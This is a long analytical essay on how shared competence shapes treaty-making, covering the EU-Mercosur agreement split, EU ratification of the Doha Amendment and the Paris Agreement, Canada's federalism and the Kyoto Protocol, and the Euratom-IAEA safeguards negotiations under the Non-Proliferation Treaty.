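In the order, the Vice-President did not rule on whether the split was lawful, whether the Council could apply the treaty before the European Parliament's consent, or whether Poland had an arguable case. The Vice-President held that a decision's possible illegality does not in itself prove serious damage. A government that believes the EU has exceeded its competence and bypassed the national parliament therefore has to show some other harm to get emergency relief, or wait for the final judgment.

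If Parliament's request leads to an adverse Court opinion, the treaties could not enter into force, but the paragraph of Article 218 on Court opinions does not mention provisional application. ASIL doubts that the EU could decently continue to apply a treaty that had failed the Court's review. Poland's case challenges the decision on which provisional application rests, so a Polish win could end provisional application directly, although the Court may keep the effects of an annulled decision in place for a time.

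### When the Court will answer

In June, MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur trade deal takes effect provisionally as legal challenge awaits ruling* (2026) reported that people within the EU expected the opinion before the end of 2027. In November, MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026) reported that it could take until early 2028.

Earlier cases make both dates plausible. The Court's opinions on the Canadian and Singapore agreements and the Istanbul Convention took between 20 and 27 months. Counted from Parliament's vote, a similar wait would put this opinion between September 2027 and April 2028. Parliament would then still have to vote on consent, and every member state would have to ratify the partnership agreement. Kübek thinks ratification could easily take more than ten years.

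### What the split bought

The trade rules took effect three and a half months after signature, compared with almost eleven months for the EU's agreement with Canada and thirteen for its agreement with Singapore. The split does not explain all of that speed, because the EU had also provisionally applied most of the Canadian agreement, which was a single mixed treaty. The EU saved much of the time by not waiting for the European Parliament.

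The split's main advantage so far is that it allowed the Council to approve signature by majority vote. The association agreement planned in 1999 would have failed in the Council in January 2026 because five governments were opposed. If the Court approves and Parliament consents, the split will also allow the interim agreement to enter fully into force without a vote in any national parliament. Until then, Mercosur's trade rules remain provisional, like Canada's, and two pending cases put them at risk.

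According to Elcano, some officials and businesses in Mercosur countries feared that the referral could become a delaying tactic, and their governments have reason to worry. Senior EU officials told MercoPress that provisional application would be hard to reverse, citing the Canadian agreement. They are probably right, but national parliaments object partly for this reason, since the trade rules may become permanent in practice before anyone has settled whether the procedure was lawful.

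Opposition to the deal itself seems to have caused most of the trouble. The EU also split its agreement with Chile, one of the three that ministers had promised to keep mixed. Chile's interim trade agreement entered into force in February 2025 without a request for a Court opinion. The Commission proposed the same two-treaty form for Mexico, according to an announcement reproduced by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. Mercosur's beef, poultry and sugar gave farmers and their governments a much stronger reason to look for a legal objection.

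If the ministers had left open in 1999 and 2018 whether the result would be one treaty or two, Parliament could not have argued that the Commission had departed from its instructions. They were more careful in their 2026 decision on the AI convention, which leaves the division of competence in any later AI treaty to be assessed once that treaty's content is known.

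## Climate: joint EU ratification and Canada's Kyoto commitment

The EU could adopt its trade rules without the approval of national parliaments because it has sole authority over trade policy. Climate policy is a shared competence, and both the EU and its member states have joined the UN's climate treaties. For each new treaty, governments have had to decide whether the EU should wait for every member to ratify. The EU took five years to ratify a 2012 amendment to the Kyoto Protocol but less than ten months to ratify the 2015 Paris Agreement, although EU law let it ratify both without waiting.

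Canada's difficulty with Kyoto came after ratification. Its federal government had accepted a target for the whole country, but the provinces controlled much of the oil, gas and electricity production that caused the emissions.

### A shared target and a shared date

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, limited the greenhouse gas emissions of developed countries, at first for 2008 to 2012. Article 4 allows parties to meet their commitments jointly by adding their limits together and agreeing how much each may emit. All of them comply if the group stays within the total. The EU's 15 members at the time used this method, and they and the EU all deposited their ratifications on 31 May 2002.

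On 8 December 2012, in Doha, the Kyoto parties adopted an amendment that set a second round of emissions limits from 1 January 2013 to 31 December 2020. The EU, its member states and Iceland promised to keep their average annual emissions at 80% of the base-year level (the base year is 1990 for most countries). The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2015/1339* (2015) makes the EU responsible for emissions from the power stations, factories and other sites in its carbon market, and each member state responsible for most of the rest, such as transport, buildings and farming.

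This arrangement gave the governments legal reasons to ratify together. Kyoto required parties with a joint target to report its terms on the day they deposited their ratifications. The EU and its members were also jointly responsible for a total based on the emissions of all 28 states, so if one state stayed out, the others would be responsible for emissions that state had no treaty duty to limit.

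The 2015 decision nevertheless asked member states only to "endeavour" to deposit their instruments at the same time as the EU, if possible in the third quarter of 2015. It also promised to return any surplus EU emission units to the member states, with extra shares for poorer countries that had cut emissions by more than a fifth. The preamble links this promise to "the unique circumstances of the ratification of the Doha Amendment", which suggests that some governments had wanted something in exchange for ratifying. Poland was among the likely beneficiaries.

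### Poland's veto

In October 2015 Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, refused to sign the Polish ratification bill. King reports in *Polish president vetoes Kyoto Protocol, pending new analysis* that Duda wanted more time to study its effect on the economy. The conservative party Law and Justice had just won a parliamentary election after promising to protect the coal industry. The outgoing parliament could have overturned the veto only with a three-fifths majority, Digital Journal reported.

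Other governments held back their ratification documents while they waited for Poland. Germany had completed its documents more than a year before it deposited them, according to Clean Energy Wire's *COP23*. On 14 November 2017, during the UN climate conference, Germany, Belgium, Spain and Sweden stopped waiting and deposited theirs. Two days later, the European Commission announced in *EU to conclude ratification for second Kyoto Protocol commitment period* (2017) that the EU and its members intended to finish ratifying by the end of the year. It counted 30 separate procedures, one in each of the 28 member states, one in Iceland and one for the EU.

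The EU deposited its acceptance of the Doha Amendment on 21 December 2017, as did eleven member states. Sixteen others had already done so, leaving only Poland, according to the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol*. Polish President Duda signed a new bill in March 2018. The EU had joined three months earlier, although Reuters' *Poland's president signs bill on global climate deal amendment* (2018) reported that it had to wait for all its members and could now join. Poland deposited its acceptance on 28 September 2018.

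Poland attached a declaration that framed its objections in terms of competence. It stated that because the EU and its members shared competence over the amendment's subject, nobody could perform the obligations until all of them had deposited their instruments. Italy had made much the same declaration in 2016. Neither the protocol nor the amendment contains such a condition.

Poland also argued in its declaration that the amendment significantly affected member states' "choice between different energy sources". This wording closely follows Article 192(2) TFEU, which requires unanimity in the Council for environmental measures that significantly affect that choice. Ministers had approved the amendment under Article 192(1), which requires only a qualified majority. In June 2018 Poland lost a case in the EU Court of Justice in which it had made a similar argument against a reform of the carbon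 market.

Poland's main concern was probably coal, because Duda had justified the veto on economic grounds. The disagreement over competence also lengthened the delay, because the other governments tried to ratify together and so let one president's veto hold up the EU and every state that was willing to wait. They could have gone ahead without Poland at any point after ministers approved the amendment in July 2015, as they eventually did in December 2017.

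### One day in force

The amendment needed 144 acceptances, three quarters of Kyoto's parties, and the UNFCCC, the UN's climate secretariat, did not count the EU's own. It would take effect on the ninetieth day after the 144th. Jamaica deposited its acceptance on 1 October 2020, and Nigeria deposited the 144th the next day. The United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020) set entry into force for 31 December 2020, the last day of the period the amendment governed. If Nigeria had deposited a day later, the amendment would have entered into force after the emission limits it set had expired.

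The EU's slow ratification did not cause the amendment's late entry into force. When Poland deposited its acceptance in September 2018, completing the EU's side, the amendment still needed 28 more, which took another two years. Prompt EU ratification in 2015 might have encouraged other countries, but there is little sign that they were waiting for Europe. Most of the countries that had not ratified had little reason to hurry. In late 2020 they were developing countries with no targets to meet, according to Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020).

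The delay had little effect on European emissions. Karsten Sach, Germany's chief climate negotiator, told Clean Energy Wire that EU law had fully implemented the amendment since 2012. By 2014 the EU's emissions were 24% below the 1990 level. But the EU lost some standing with poorer countries because it was asking others to ratify a commitment it had not yet formally accepted.

### The Paris fast track

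Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015. It would enter into force 30 days after at least 55 parties, representing at least 55% of global emissions, had ratified it. In June 2016 EU ministers still planned for the EU and its members to submit their ratifications together. *When will the European Union ratify the Paris Agreement?* (Yeo, 2016) described an unpublished opinion by the EU's lawyers that supported this plan. The lawyers argued that if the EU ratified first, it might end up performing duties that belonged to its members, and if members ratified first, they might intrude on the EU's powers. They also cited the EU's duty to present a united front abroad.

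Several governments did not expect to finish ratifying the treaty until 2017. Some wanted to know their national emissions targets for 2030 before asking their parliaments to approve it, and the Commission had not yet proposed those targets.

The United States and China ratified the Paris Agreement in early September 2016, much sooner than most people expected. EU ministers feared that the two largest polluters would leave them behind, according to *EU agrees to ratify Paris climate deal* (2016). The EU wanted to be a party by the time a UN climate conference opened in Marrakech on 7 November.

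At a special meeting on 30 September, the environment ministers agreed unanimously that the EU could ratify first. According to the Council of the European Union's *Preparations for the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change meetings* (2016), they agreed that the EU should deposit its ratification by 7 October "in the present circumstances", and that member states would deposit theirs at the same time or as soon as possible afterwards.

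Agence Europe's *Council decision on EU ratification of Paris Agreement expected before 7 October* reports that the governments wanted a joint statement by the Council, the Commission and the member states in return. The statement would say that the procedure set no precedent and would stress the role of national parliaments, an issue that mattered to Denmark, Ireland, Italy and Poland. It would also call for countries to keep their place in the negotiations if they were not yet ready. Poland's environment minister had written to the other ministers that week to ask them to accept new coal-fired power stations in Poland, but no delegation threatened to block the decision.

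The procedure was a clear change of practice for a climate treaty. Agence Europe overstated this by calling it unprecedented for a mixed agreement, because the EU had joined the UN convention on the rights of disabled people in 2010, years before Finland, Ireland and the Netherlands ratified it.

The European Parliament consented on 4 October by 610 votes to 38, with 31 abstentions. The next day, the Council adopted its decision and the EU deposited its ratification, together with Austria, France, Germany, Hungary, Malta, Portugal and Slovakia.

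### How the emissions counted

The EU's own ratification added nothing toward the 55% threshold. The UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21* lists the EU at 12.08% of global emissions, but this is the sum of its members' shares, and a note explains that it is not counted in addition to them. Some observers were unsure whether an EU deposit would bring in the full 12%. ExchangeMonitor calculated in *GHG Daily Monitor Vol. 1 No. 180* that if only the seven states that were ready counted, they would add 4.57%.

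The totals published by IISD, a policy institute that reports on UN negotiations, match the lower figure exactly:

| Ratifications | Share of emissions |
|---|---|
| 63 parties by 4 October 2016 | 52.11% |
| Seven EU member states, 5 October | 4.57% |
| Canada, 5 October | 1.95% |
| Bolivia and Nepal, 5 October | 0.19% |
| The EU itself, 5 October | Nothing additional |
| Total | 58.82% |

Without the seven member states, the total on 5 October would have been 54.25%, just short of the threshold. Indonesia, South Africa and South Korea ratified within the next month, so the agreement would probably have reached the threshold anyway, but too late to be in force when the Marrakech conference opened. Instead, it entered into force on 4 November 2016, three days before the opening.

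The political decision on the EU's ratification therefore mattered mostly because it let the seven governments stop waiting. Germany and France accounted for 3.9 of the seven's 4.57 percentage points.

### Why the EU could go first

EU law had never required the EU to wait for national ratifications, because Article 218 TFEU does not make the Council's decision depend on them. A diplomat told Agence Europe at the time that there was "no legal obstacle" to separate deposits, and the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed this five years later in its opinion on the Istanbul Convention.

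The Paris Agreement also made early ratification easier than the Kyoto Protocol had. Under Article 4, parties submit the terms of a joint target with their climate plans, not when they ratify, so the EU could ratify before its members had agreed how to divide the 2030 target. They adopted that division only in 2018.

Article 20 of the agreement addresses the danger that the EU's lawyers had identified. If an organisation such as the EU joins without any of its member states, it takes on all the obligations. If at least one member state is also a party, the organisation and its members decide who is responsible for what. Because seven states deposited their ratifications on the same day as the EU, it never had to answer for the whole agreement alone. The EU's declaration of competence, reproduced in the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2016), lists the environmental aims the EU may pursue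 through treaties but does not divide the agreement's duties article by article.

| | Doha Amendment | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 8 December 2012 | 12 December 2015 |
| Council decision for the EU | 13 July 2015 | 5 October 2016 |
| EU deposit | 21 December 2017 | 5 October 2016 |
| Member states that had deposited by then | 27 of 28 | 7 of 28 |
| Last member state | Poland, 28 September 2018 | Czech Republic, 5 October 2017 |
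| Entry into force | 31 December 2020 | 4 November 2016 |

If the EU had waited for every member, it would have joined the Paris Agreement a year later than it did. Poland was not the obstacle this time, as it deposited its ratification two days after the EU. The ministers had insisted that the Paris procedure set no precedent, but 14 months later the EU ratified the Doha Amendment before Poland had done so.

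### The Labour Conventions case

A treaty gives Canada's federal Parliament no new power to legislate. This rule comes from a dispute over labour laws. In 1935 R. B. Bennett's government ratified three International Labour Organization conventions, on the eight-hour day, weekly rest and minimum wages. Parliament then passed three laws to apply them across the country. Bennett lost an election that autumn, and the new government asked the courts whether the laws were valid.

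The Supreme Court of Canada split three to three. The case went on to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, which held all three laws invalid in *Attorney General for Canada v Attorney General for Ontario* (1937).

Lord Atkin, who wrote the judgment, separated making a treaty from carrying it out. The federal government could make the treaty, but if carrying it out meant changing the law, whether Parliament or the provinces could change it depended on the subject. Working conditions fell under "property and civil rights", which the constitution gives to the provinces. The constitution did let Parliament carry out treaties that the British Empire had made for Canada, but Canada had made these treaties for itself. Atkin reasoned that if Parliament could carry out any treaty Canada made, Ottawa could take over any provincial subject by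 signing an agreement about it with a foreign country.

Canada's governments have adapted to the rule, though this has slowed ratification. Ottawa usually seeks the provinces' support before it ratifies labour treaties, and it ratified the 1949 convention on collective bargaining only in 2017. The same rule would apply to any provincial subjects covered by the Council of Europe's AI convention, which Canada has signed.

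### Alberta and the ratification of 2002

Canada signed the Kyoto Protocol in April 1998 and agreed to cut its average emissions over 2008 to 2012 to 6% below the 1990 level. The provinces own most of the country's oil and gas, and a 1982 constitutional amendment gives them exclusive power over the development of those resources and over electricity generation. The protocol had no federal clause limiting Canada's duties to what Ottawa could do alone.

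In September 2002 Prime Minister Jean Chrétien announced that Parliament would vote on ratification before the end of the year. Alberta's premier, Ralph Klein, led the opposition, arguing that the target would damage the oil industry, particularly since the United States had rejected Kyoto in 2001, and that Ottawa was interfering with resources that belonged to the province. Quebec and Manitoba supported ratification. The provinces and territories jointly asked for a meeting of all the heads of government first, but Chrétien went ahead without one.

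Alberta talked of going to court, but it had little to challenge, because ratification is a federal decision and does not change domestic law. Instead, it passed the Climate Change and Emissions Management Act in 2003. The act describes carbon dioxide and methane as closely tied to the management of natural resources, which is under provincial jurisdiction. It set a target for emissions per unit of economic output, so total emissions could keep rising as the economy grew.

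The House of Commons voted 195 to 77 to support ratification on 10 December 2002, and Canada deposited its ratification a week later. The next day the natural resources minister, Herb Dhaliwal, assured the oil industry in a letter that its costs would not exceed C$15 per tonne of emissions.

### From ratification to withdrawal

Chrétien's government and its Liberal successor under Paul Martin relied mainly on subsidies, public campaigns and talks with industry about voluntary or negotiated targets. In 2005 Martin's government added greenhouse gases to the list of substances it could regulate under federal environmental law. It lost power in early 2006 without having limited industrial emissions.

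Stephen Harper's Conservative government regarded the Kyoto target as unreachable. In 2007 the opposition parties, which held a majority in Parliament, passed the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act, which required the government to plan for meeting the target. The government published a plan that openly fell short of the target. Friends of the Earth sued, but in 2008 the Federal Court ruled that enforcing this duty was a matter for Parliament, not judges.

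Environment minister Peter Kent announced Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol on 12 December 2011. He said that staying in would mean spending about C$14 billion on foreign emission credits, and that a treaty without the United States and China could not work. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, a year after the UN received formal notice and 16 days before the first commitment period ended, so Canada avoided the penalty for missing its target. Its emissions in 2012 were about 18% higher than in 1990. Climate Home News notes that Canada, Japan and Russia also refused to take on targets for the second period.

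### Provincial authority or federal politics

Provincial authority constrained Ottawa. Alberta's oil sands production was growing quickly, and the federal government could not set provincial royalties, license oil projects on provincial land or decide which power stations a province built. Any national plan depended partly on governments that had opposed the target. The threat of a long constitutional case probably also made federal ministers prefer negotiation to regulation.

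But Ottawa had powers that it chose not to use. It could levy taxes and buy emission credits abroad without any province's agreement. In *R v Hydro-Québec* (1997), five years before ratification, the Supreme Court had upheld federal controls on toxic substances under Parliament's criminal law power. The federal government had already used its environmental laws to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as the 1987 Montreal Protocol required.

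Harper's government used federal environmental law to limit emissions from new cars in 2010 and from coal-fired power stations in 2012. Alberta began charging large emitters that missed their targets C$15 per tonne in 2007. Both levels of government had the power to act on emissions, but neither did enough to meet the Kyoto target.

Federal politics therefore explains more of Canada's failure on Kyoto than provincial authority does. The constitution neither stopped Canada from joining the treaty nor forced it to leave, and no court struck down a federal climate measure during the Kyoto years, because Ottawa tried so few. The case for blaming the provinces is stronger for the Liberal years, when ministers wanted to meet the target but held back from imposing costs on Alberta. It is weak for the withdrawal, which a government that disliked the treaty justified by its cost.

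### The 2021 carbon pricing ruling

Canada ratified the Paris Agreement on the same day as the EU, again before all its provinces had agreed on how to carry it out. In 2018 Parliament passed the Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act, which sets a minimum national carbon price through a fuel charge and a separate system for large industrial emitters. Both apply only in provinces whose own pricing is too weak. Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta challenged the Act. Appeal courts in Saskatchewan and Ontario upheld it, but Alberta's found it unconstitutional.

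On 25 March 2021 the Supreme Court upheld the Act by six votes to three. The majority relied on Parliament's power to legislate for the "peace, order, and good government" of Canada, which covers matters of national concern that the provinces cannot handle alone. Chief Justice Richard Wagner reasoned that emissions cross provincial borders and that a province with no carbon price could undo the others' efforts. The provinces could not constitutionally bind one another to a minimum price. Objections from the dissenting judges included that the provinces could price carbon themselves and that the Act gave the federal cabinet too much discretion.

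The ruling did not overturn the Labour Conventions case. The majority treated the Paris Agreement as evidence that climate change was a matter of national concern, but repeated that Parliament has no separate power to carry out treaties. The federal government still needs a basis in its ordinary powers for each law that a treaty requires. It now has one for carbon prices, which removes much of the legal doubt that federal plans faced in 2002.

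The power that the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling gave Ottawa is narrow. It covers a minimum price on greenhouse gas emissions, and provinces may design their own systems as long as they meet it. In October 2023 the Court found much of the federal Impact Assessment Act unconstitutional and explained that the 2021 ruling had not given Ottawa general control over emissions. On 1 April 2025, Prime Minister Mark Carney's government cut the fuel charge to zero because it had become unpopular, but kept the pricing system for large industry.

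## Arms control: Euratom and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Arms Trade Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 created a harder problem for Europe than the climate treaties did, because it gave an international agency a job that a European one was already doing. The treaty accepts only five states as nuclear powers. Every other party must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it is not diverting civil nuclear material to bombs. Five of the six members of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, would have to accept those checks, but Euratom's inspectors had been visiting their nuclear sites for years.

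Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany refused to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty until Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had agreed how to share inspections. They ratified on 2 May 1975, almost seven years after the treaty opened for signature. Their safeguards agreement with the IAEA did not take effect until February 1977.

### Two inspectorates for the same plants

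The Euratom Treaty of 1957 created a common market in nuclear materials. Article 77 requires the European Commission to make sure that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its declared use. The records, measurements, seals and inspections used for this are called safeguards. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) still describes them as an exclusive competence of Euratom.

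According to a paper put before the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, carrying out the NPT would have legal consequences for the supply of nuclear materials, access to resources, free movement and safeguards, all of which bore directly on Euratom's powers.

The Euratom Treaty also gave the Commission unusually direct control over member states' treaties. Under Article 103, a government must send the Commission any draft agreement with another country or organisation on a nuclear subject. The Commission then has a month to object to clauses that impede the application of the Euratom Treaty. If it does, the government may not conclude the agreement until it has resolved the objections or won a ruling from the Court of Justice.

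In July 1968 NZPA-Reuter's *More Will Sign Soon* reported that Italy, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands would sign the NPT once the Commission gave them clearance. Belgium signed on 20 August 1968, according to the treaty register compiled by the JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. Luxembourg and the Netherlands also signed that month, Italy in January 1969 and West Germany on 28 November 1969. France, the sixth member, had its own nuclear weapons and did not join the treaty until 1992.

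### An article that did not name Euratom

The dispute had already delayed the treaty's drafting, as George Bunn, an American negotiator, describes in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006). The first American draft, in August 1965, referred to IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards", which left room for Euratom. The Soviet Union wanted IAEA inspection in every Euratom country except France. *Intelligence Note from Thomas L. Hughes to the Acting Secretary* reported in April 1967 that Moscow insisted on an article naming only the IAEA.

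With the Commission's support, the non-nuclear members of Euratom instead demanded that their system count as equal to the IAEA's and that the IAEA exempt them from its own, according to an article in the IAEA's Bulletin. Some of their reasons had little to do with law. West Germany and Italy did not want Soviet citizens inspecting their plants on the IAEA's behalf. Industrial countries also feared that inspectors might steal commercial secrets, and they resented that the nuclear powers' civil plants would escape inspection.

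An official at the US arms control agency suggested that Euratom's inspectors act like a company's bookkeepers, and the IAEA's like outside auditors who periodically check the books. Euratom's members could not agree on this, and the American draft of 1966 left out inspection.

A Soviet diplomat, Roland Timerbaev, supplied the wording that broke the deadlock. Non-nuclear states would have to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA, "either individually or together with other States". This let Euratom's members make one agreement as a group without the treaty mentioning Euratom. Neither delegation had authority to change its government's position, so the Americans reported the text to Washington as a Soviet draft and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one.

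In October 1967 Robert Schaetzel, the American ambassador to the European Communities, argued for this reading in his *Aide-Memoire to Commissioner Martino* (1967). The two superpowers consulted their allies and presented an agreed article in Geneva on 18 January 1968. Euratom's members still had no common position on it.

The compromise let the treaty open for signature that July by leaving the dispute over the two inspectorates to a later agreement. It also gave Euratom's members a strong bargaining position, since they could sign the treaty and then decline to ratify it until they were satisfied with the terms of inspection. Bunn thinks this is how they protected Euratom's position.

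### The condition attached to ratification

When West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it announced in a note and statement that it would postpone ratification until the Commission and the IAEA had reached agreement. The inspection procedures had to leave the rights and duties of Euratom and its members unaffected, "in accordance with the opinion rendered by the Commission" under Article 103. IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020) reproduces both documents.

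If West Germany had ratified first and then accepted ordinary IAEA inspection on its own, it might have promised the IAEA things that only Euratom could deliver, such as accounts of nuclear material moving between member states. It could also have breached the Euratom Treaty.

The same documents contain many demands that had nothing to do with competence. West Germany wanted assurances on NATO's protection, freedom of research and the cost of inspections, and it insisted that signing the treaty did not mean recognising East Germany. It would ratify only if the agreement also met its demands on costs and on confining inspections to certain strategic points in a plant. The legal argument was sound, but it also served as cover for hard bargaining over industrial interests.

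### From model rules to a joint agreement

The IAEA first needed standard rules for inspecting whole countries, because until then it had mostly inspected individual plants and shipments. A committee open to all its members worked on the rules from June 1970 to March 1971. Euratom's members pressed hard there and won two limits that applied to everyone. Safeguards would cover nuclear material rather than plant and equipment as such, and inspectors on routine visits would go only to strategic points agreed in advance.

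In exchange, they accepted that the IAEA could make its own measurements instead of only reviewing a government's findings, and that it could ask for wider access in a special inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union had both insisted on independent measurement.

The Council of Ministers then authorised the Commission to negotiate for Euratom under Articles 101 and 102 of the Euratom Treaty, which *Agreement on Safeguards Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1973) cites as the legal basis. The ministers instructed the Commission to seek an arrangement in which Euratom would apply the safeguards required by the NPT and the IAEA would make spot checks on Euratom's work. The IAEA's negotiators found this unacceptable because the NPT gives the IAEA the task of applying safeguards.

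According to Fischer's *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, the talks began in November 1971 and produced a text in July 1972, after seven rounds. The Council of Ministers approved it in September, and the IAEA's Board of Governors shortly afterwards. Representatives of seven states, Euratom and the IAEA signed it in Brussels on 5 April 1973. The two extra states were Denmark and Ireland, which had just joined the Community. Both already had ordinary agreements with the IAEA that the new one would replace.

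### How the agreement divides the work

The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany* (1973) contains the full agreement, known by its document number, INFCIRC/193. The main part closely follows the IAEA's standard rules, usually with the Community in place of the state. A 25-article protocol sets out how the two inspectorates work together.

| Task | Euratom | IAEA |
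|---|---|---|
| Accounts of nuclear material | Collects operators' reports, checks them and keeps central accounts | Receives the results every month |
| Plant designs | Examines them jointly with the IAEA | Examines them jointly with Euratom |
| Routine inspections | Carries out its full programme | Attends some of Euratom's inspections, and learns by observation where that is enough |
| Samples | Selects batches at random and takes samples | Takes its samples from the same batches, usually at the same time |
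| Inspection reports | Hands over working papers or reports for every inspection under the agreement | Uses them in reaching its conclusions |
| Conclusion | Satisfies itself under the Euratom Treaty | Verifies Euratom's findings, partly through its own measurements |

Fischer, an IAEA official, explains the reasoning with an example. Euratom asks the operator of a fuel plant for samples to test the operator's figures. The IAEA takes duplicates of some of them, from which it can judge the accuracy of both Euratom and the operator. The IAEA's "thin" layer of sampling over Euratom's "fatter" one gives enough assurance if the IAEA can verify the measurements and the samples are random.

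The IAEA's biggest concession was to limit its freedom to decide how much to inspect. The IAEA and Euratom agree in advance on the number of inspection days for each plant, and in normal conditions the IAEA may not exceed its share. It must also make full use of Euratom's system and avoid duplicating it. But the limit holds only while Euratom supplies its reports and carries out its own planned inspections.

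Euratom gave up its claim to be the NPT's inspectorate. The IAEA kept the right to make independent measurements and draw its own conclusions. Its inspectors can do more than observe Euratom's inspectors if they find this essential and urgent and the need was unforeseeable. Euratom can still object to a particular IAEA inspector, and the IAEA must then propose another. Repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the IAEA's Board. This right to object quietly dealt with the worry about Soviet inspectors.

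The IAEA defended these special arrangements on technical grounds, as recognition of an experienced regional inspectorate. That was only partly true, because the arrangements were also needed to secure ratification of the NPT, particularly by West Germany. Japan had no regional inspectorate but had decided not to accept worse terms than Euratom's. The IAEA gave it a similar agreement, on condition that Japan built a national inspection system as effective and independent as Euratom's.

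### Where the years went

Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany deposited their ratifications in London on 2 May 1975, as the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1976) records. The first conference to review the treaty opened in Geneva three days later, and the five would have attended as non-parties if they had not ratified by then.

| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
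|---|---|---|
| NPT opens; signatures; IAEA writes its model rules | July 1968 to November 1971 | 40 months |
| Euratom and the IAEA negotiate | November 1971 to July 1972 | 8 months |
| Approval and signature of the agreement | July 1972 to April 1973 | 9 months |
| National approvals, then ratification of the NPT | April 1973 to May 1975 | 25 months |
| Safeguards agreement takes effect | May 1975 to February 1977 | 22 months |

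The two inspectorates settled their differences in only eight months. The first stage was long partly because every non-nuclear party had to wait for the IAEA's model rules, and partly because West Germany did not sign the treaty until Willy Brandt became chancellor in October 1969. The previous coalition had been divided over it.

The last two stages took almost four years together and came after Euratom and the IAEA had agreed on everything important. The form of the agreement mattered here because the states and Euratom were both parties, which made it a mixed agreement. Under Article 102 of the Euratom Treaty, a mixed agreement may not enter into force until every member state involved has told the Commission that it applies under national law. The TFEU has no explicit rule for mixed agreements. INFCIRC/193 has a condition matching Article 102, so it could not enter into force until the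 slowest state was ready.

The governments also chose to ratify the NPT together, much as they later tried to do with the Doha Amendment on climate. The Dutch act approving the safeguards agreement dates from 1974, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, but the Netherlands did not deposit its NPT ratification until all five governments were ready.

The agreement did not take effect until 21 February 1977 because some states still had to pass laws allowing IAEA inspectors into their plants. Under the NPT, a state that ratifies after the treaty's opening months has at most 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. Counted from May 1975, that period ended in November 1976, so the agreement was late. Disputes over the detailed arrangements for some important plants continued until March 1979.

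Japan is a useful comparison because its central government did not share its authority over nuclear matters. It signed the NPT in February 1970, ratified it in June 1976 and brought its safeguards agreement into force in December 1977. West Germany took about as long, so industrial rivalry and fear of unequal treatment could by themselves delay a country with a large nuclear industry. The comparison is imperfect because Japan was partly waiting to see what terms Euratom would get.

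The competence dispute therefore explains why the treaty text took so long to agree and why ratification depended on a special deal, but it explains less of the delay that followed.

### Weaker verification, or only later?

Although the NPT promised an outside check, for nine years after it opened for signature the IAEA had no right under it to inspect the Euratom countries' whole civil nuclear industry. Euratom's own inspectors monitored the plants throughout, but the rest of the world, including the Soviet Union, had to trust an organisation run by the inspected countries and their allies.

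A loss is harder to find in INFCIRC/193 itself. The IAEA spent fewer inspection days at each plant than Euratom did, but it could measure, sample and draw its own conclusions. If the agreement had given the IAEA too little access, its inspectors would have been scarce in Euratom countries in later years, but they were there far more than necessary.

Any damage is more likely to have come from the standard rules of 1971. Euratom's members had helped to win limits that focused routine inspections everywhere on declared material at declared places. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had carried out much of its secret weapons programme in undeclared parts of a site they had been visiting.

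In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model protocol that gave inspectors more information and wider access. Euratom's non-nuclear members signed their version in September 1998, and it took effect on 30 April 2004, after all of them had completed their procedures. Other countries besides Euratom's members had wanted narrow rules in 1971, and many that had wanted strict ones accepted the result. But governments negotiating under the threat of non-ratification got concessions that applied far beyond Europe and took more than 25 years to correct.

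### Joint teams and the 1992 partnership

INFCIRC/193 obliged the IAEA and Euratom inspectorates to avoid unnecessary duplication, but they did not manage to do so for 15 years. *Safeguards in the European Union*, written in 1995 by two IAEA officials, Thorstensen and Chitumbo, describes their working methods in that period. At some plants, IAEA inspectors watched Euratom's inspectors at work, which the two bodies called the observation regime, and at others they formed joint teams.

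Both methods took a great deal of inspectors' time, which was measured in person-days (one inspector with access to a plant for up to eight hours). The IAEA alone spent about 650 person-days a year at one plant making fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium, and about 450 at a plant making ordinary uranium fuel. Its officials thought this was much more than such plants needed. In 1990 the IAEA took over 300 samples in Euratom countries. Euratom probably took at least as many, and each body analysed its own. The two bodies were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

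The duplication arose partly from how the agreement had settled the competence dispute. Each inspectorate still had a legal duty to reach its own conclusion, so neither could simply accept the other's work. Because both were responsible for the same result, the safe choice for each was to send its own inspector, even for a job that needed only one.

A joint working group began looking for an alternative in September 1991. On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the New Partnership Approach. Its main principle was "one job, one person", under which an inspector from either body could do a task for both. Quality checks would allow each body to rely on the result. The two bodies would also share instruments, laboratories, training and research, and use cameras and sensors to replace some visits.

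Blix told his Board in June 1992 that arrangements "tantamount to a delegation" of the IAEA's tasks would be unacceptable. The IAEA had taken the same position against Euratom's original instructions twenty years earlier.

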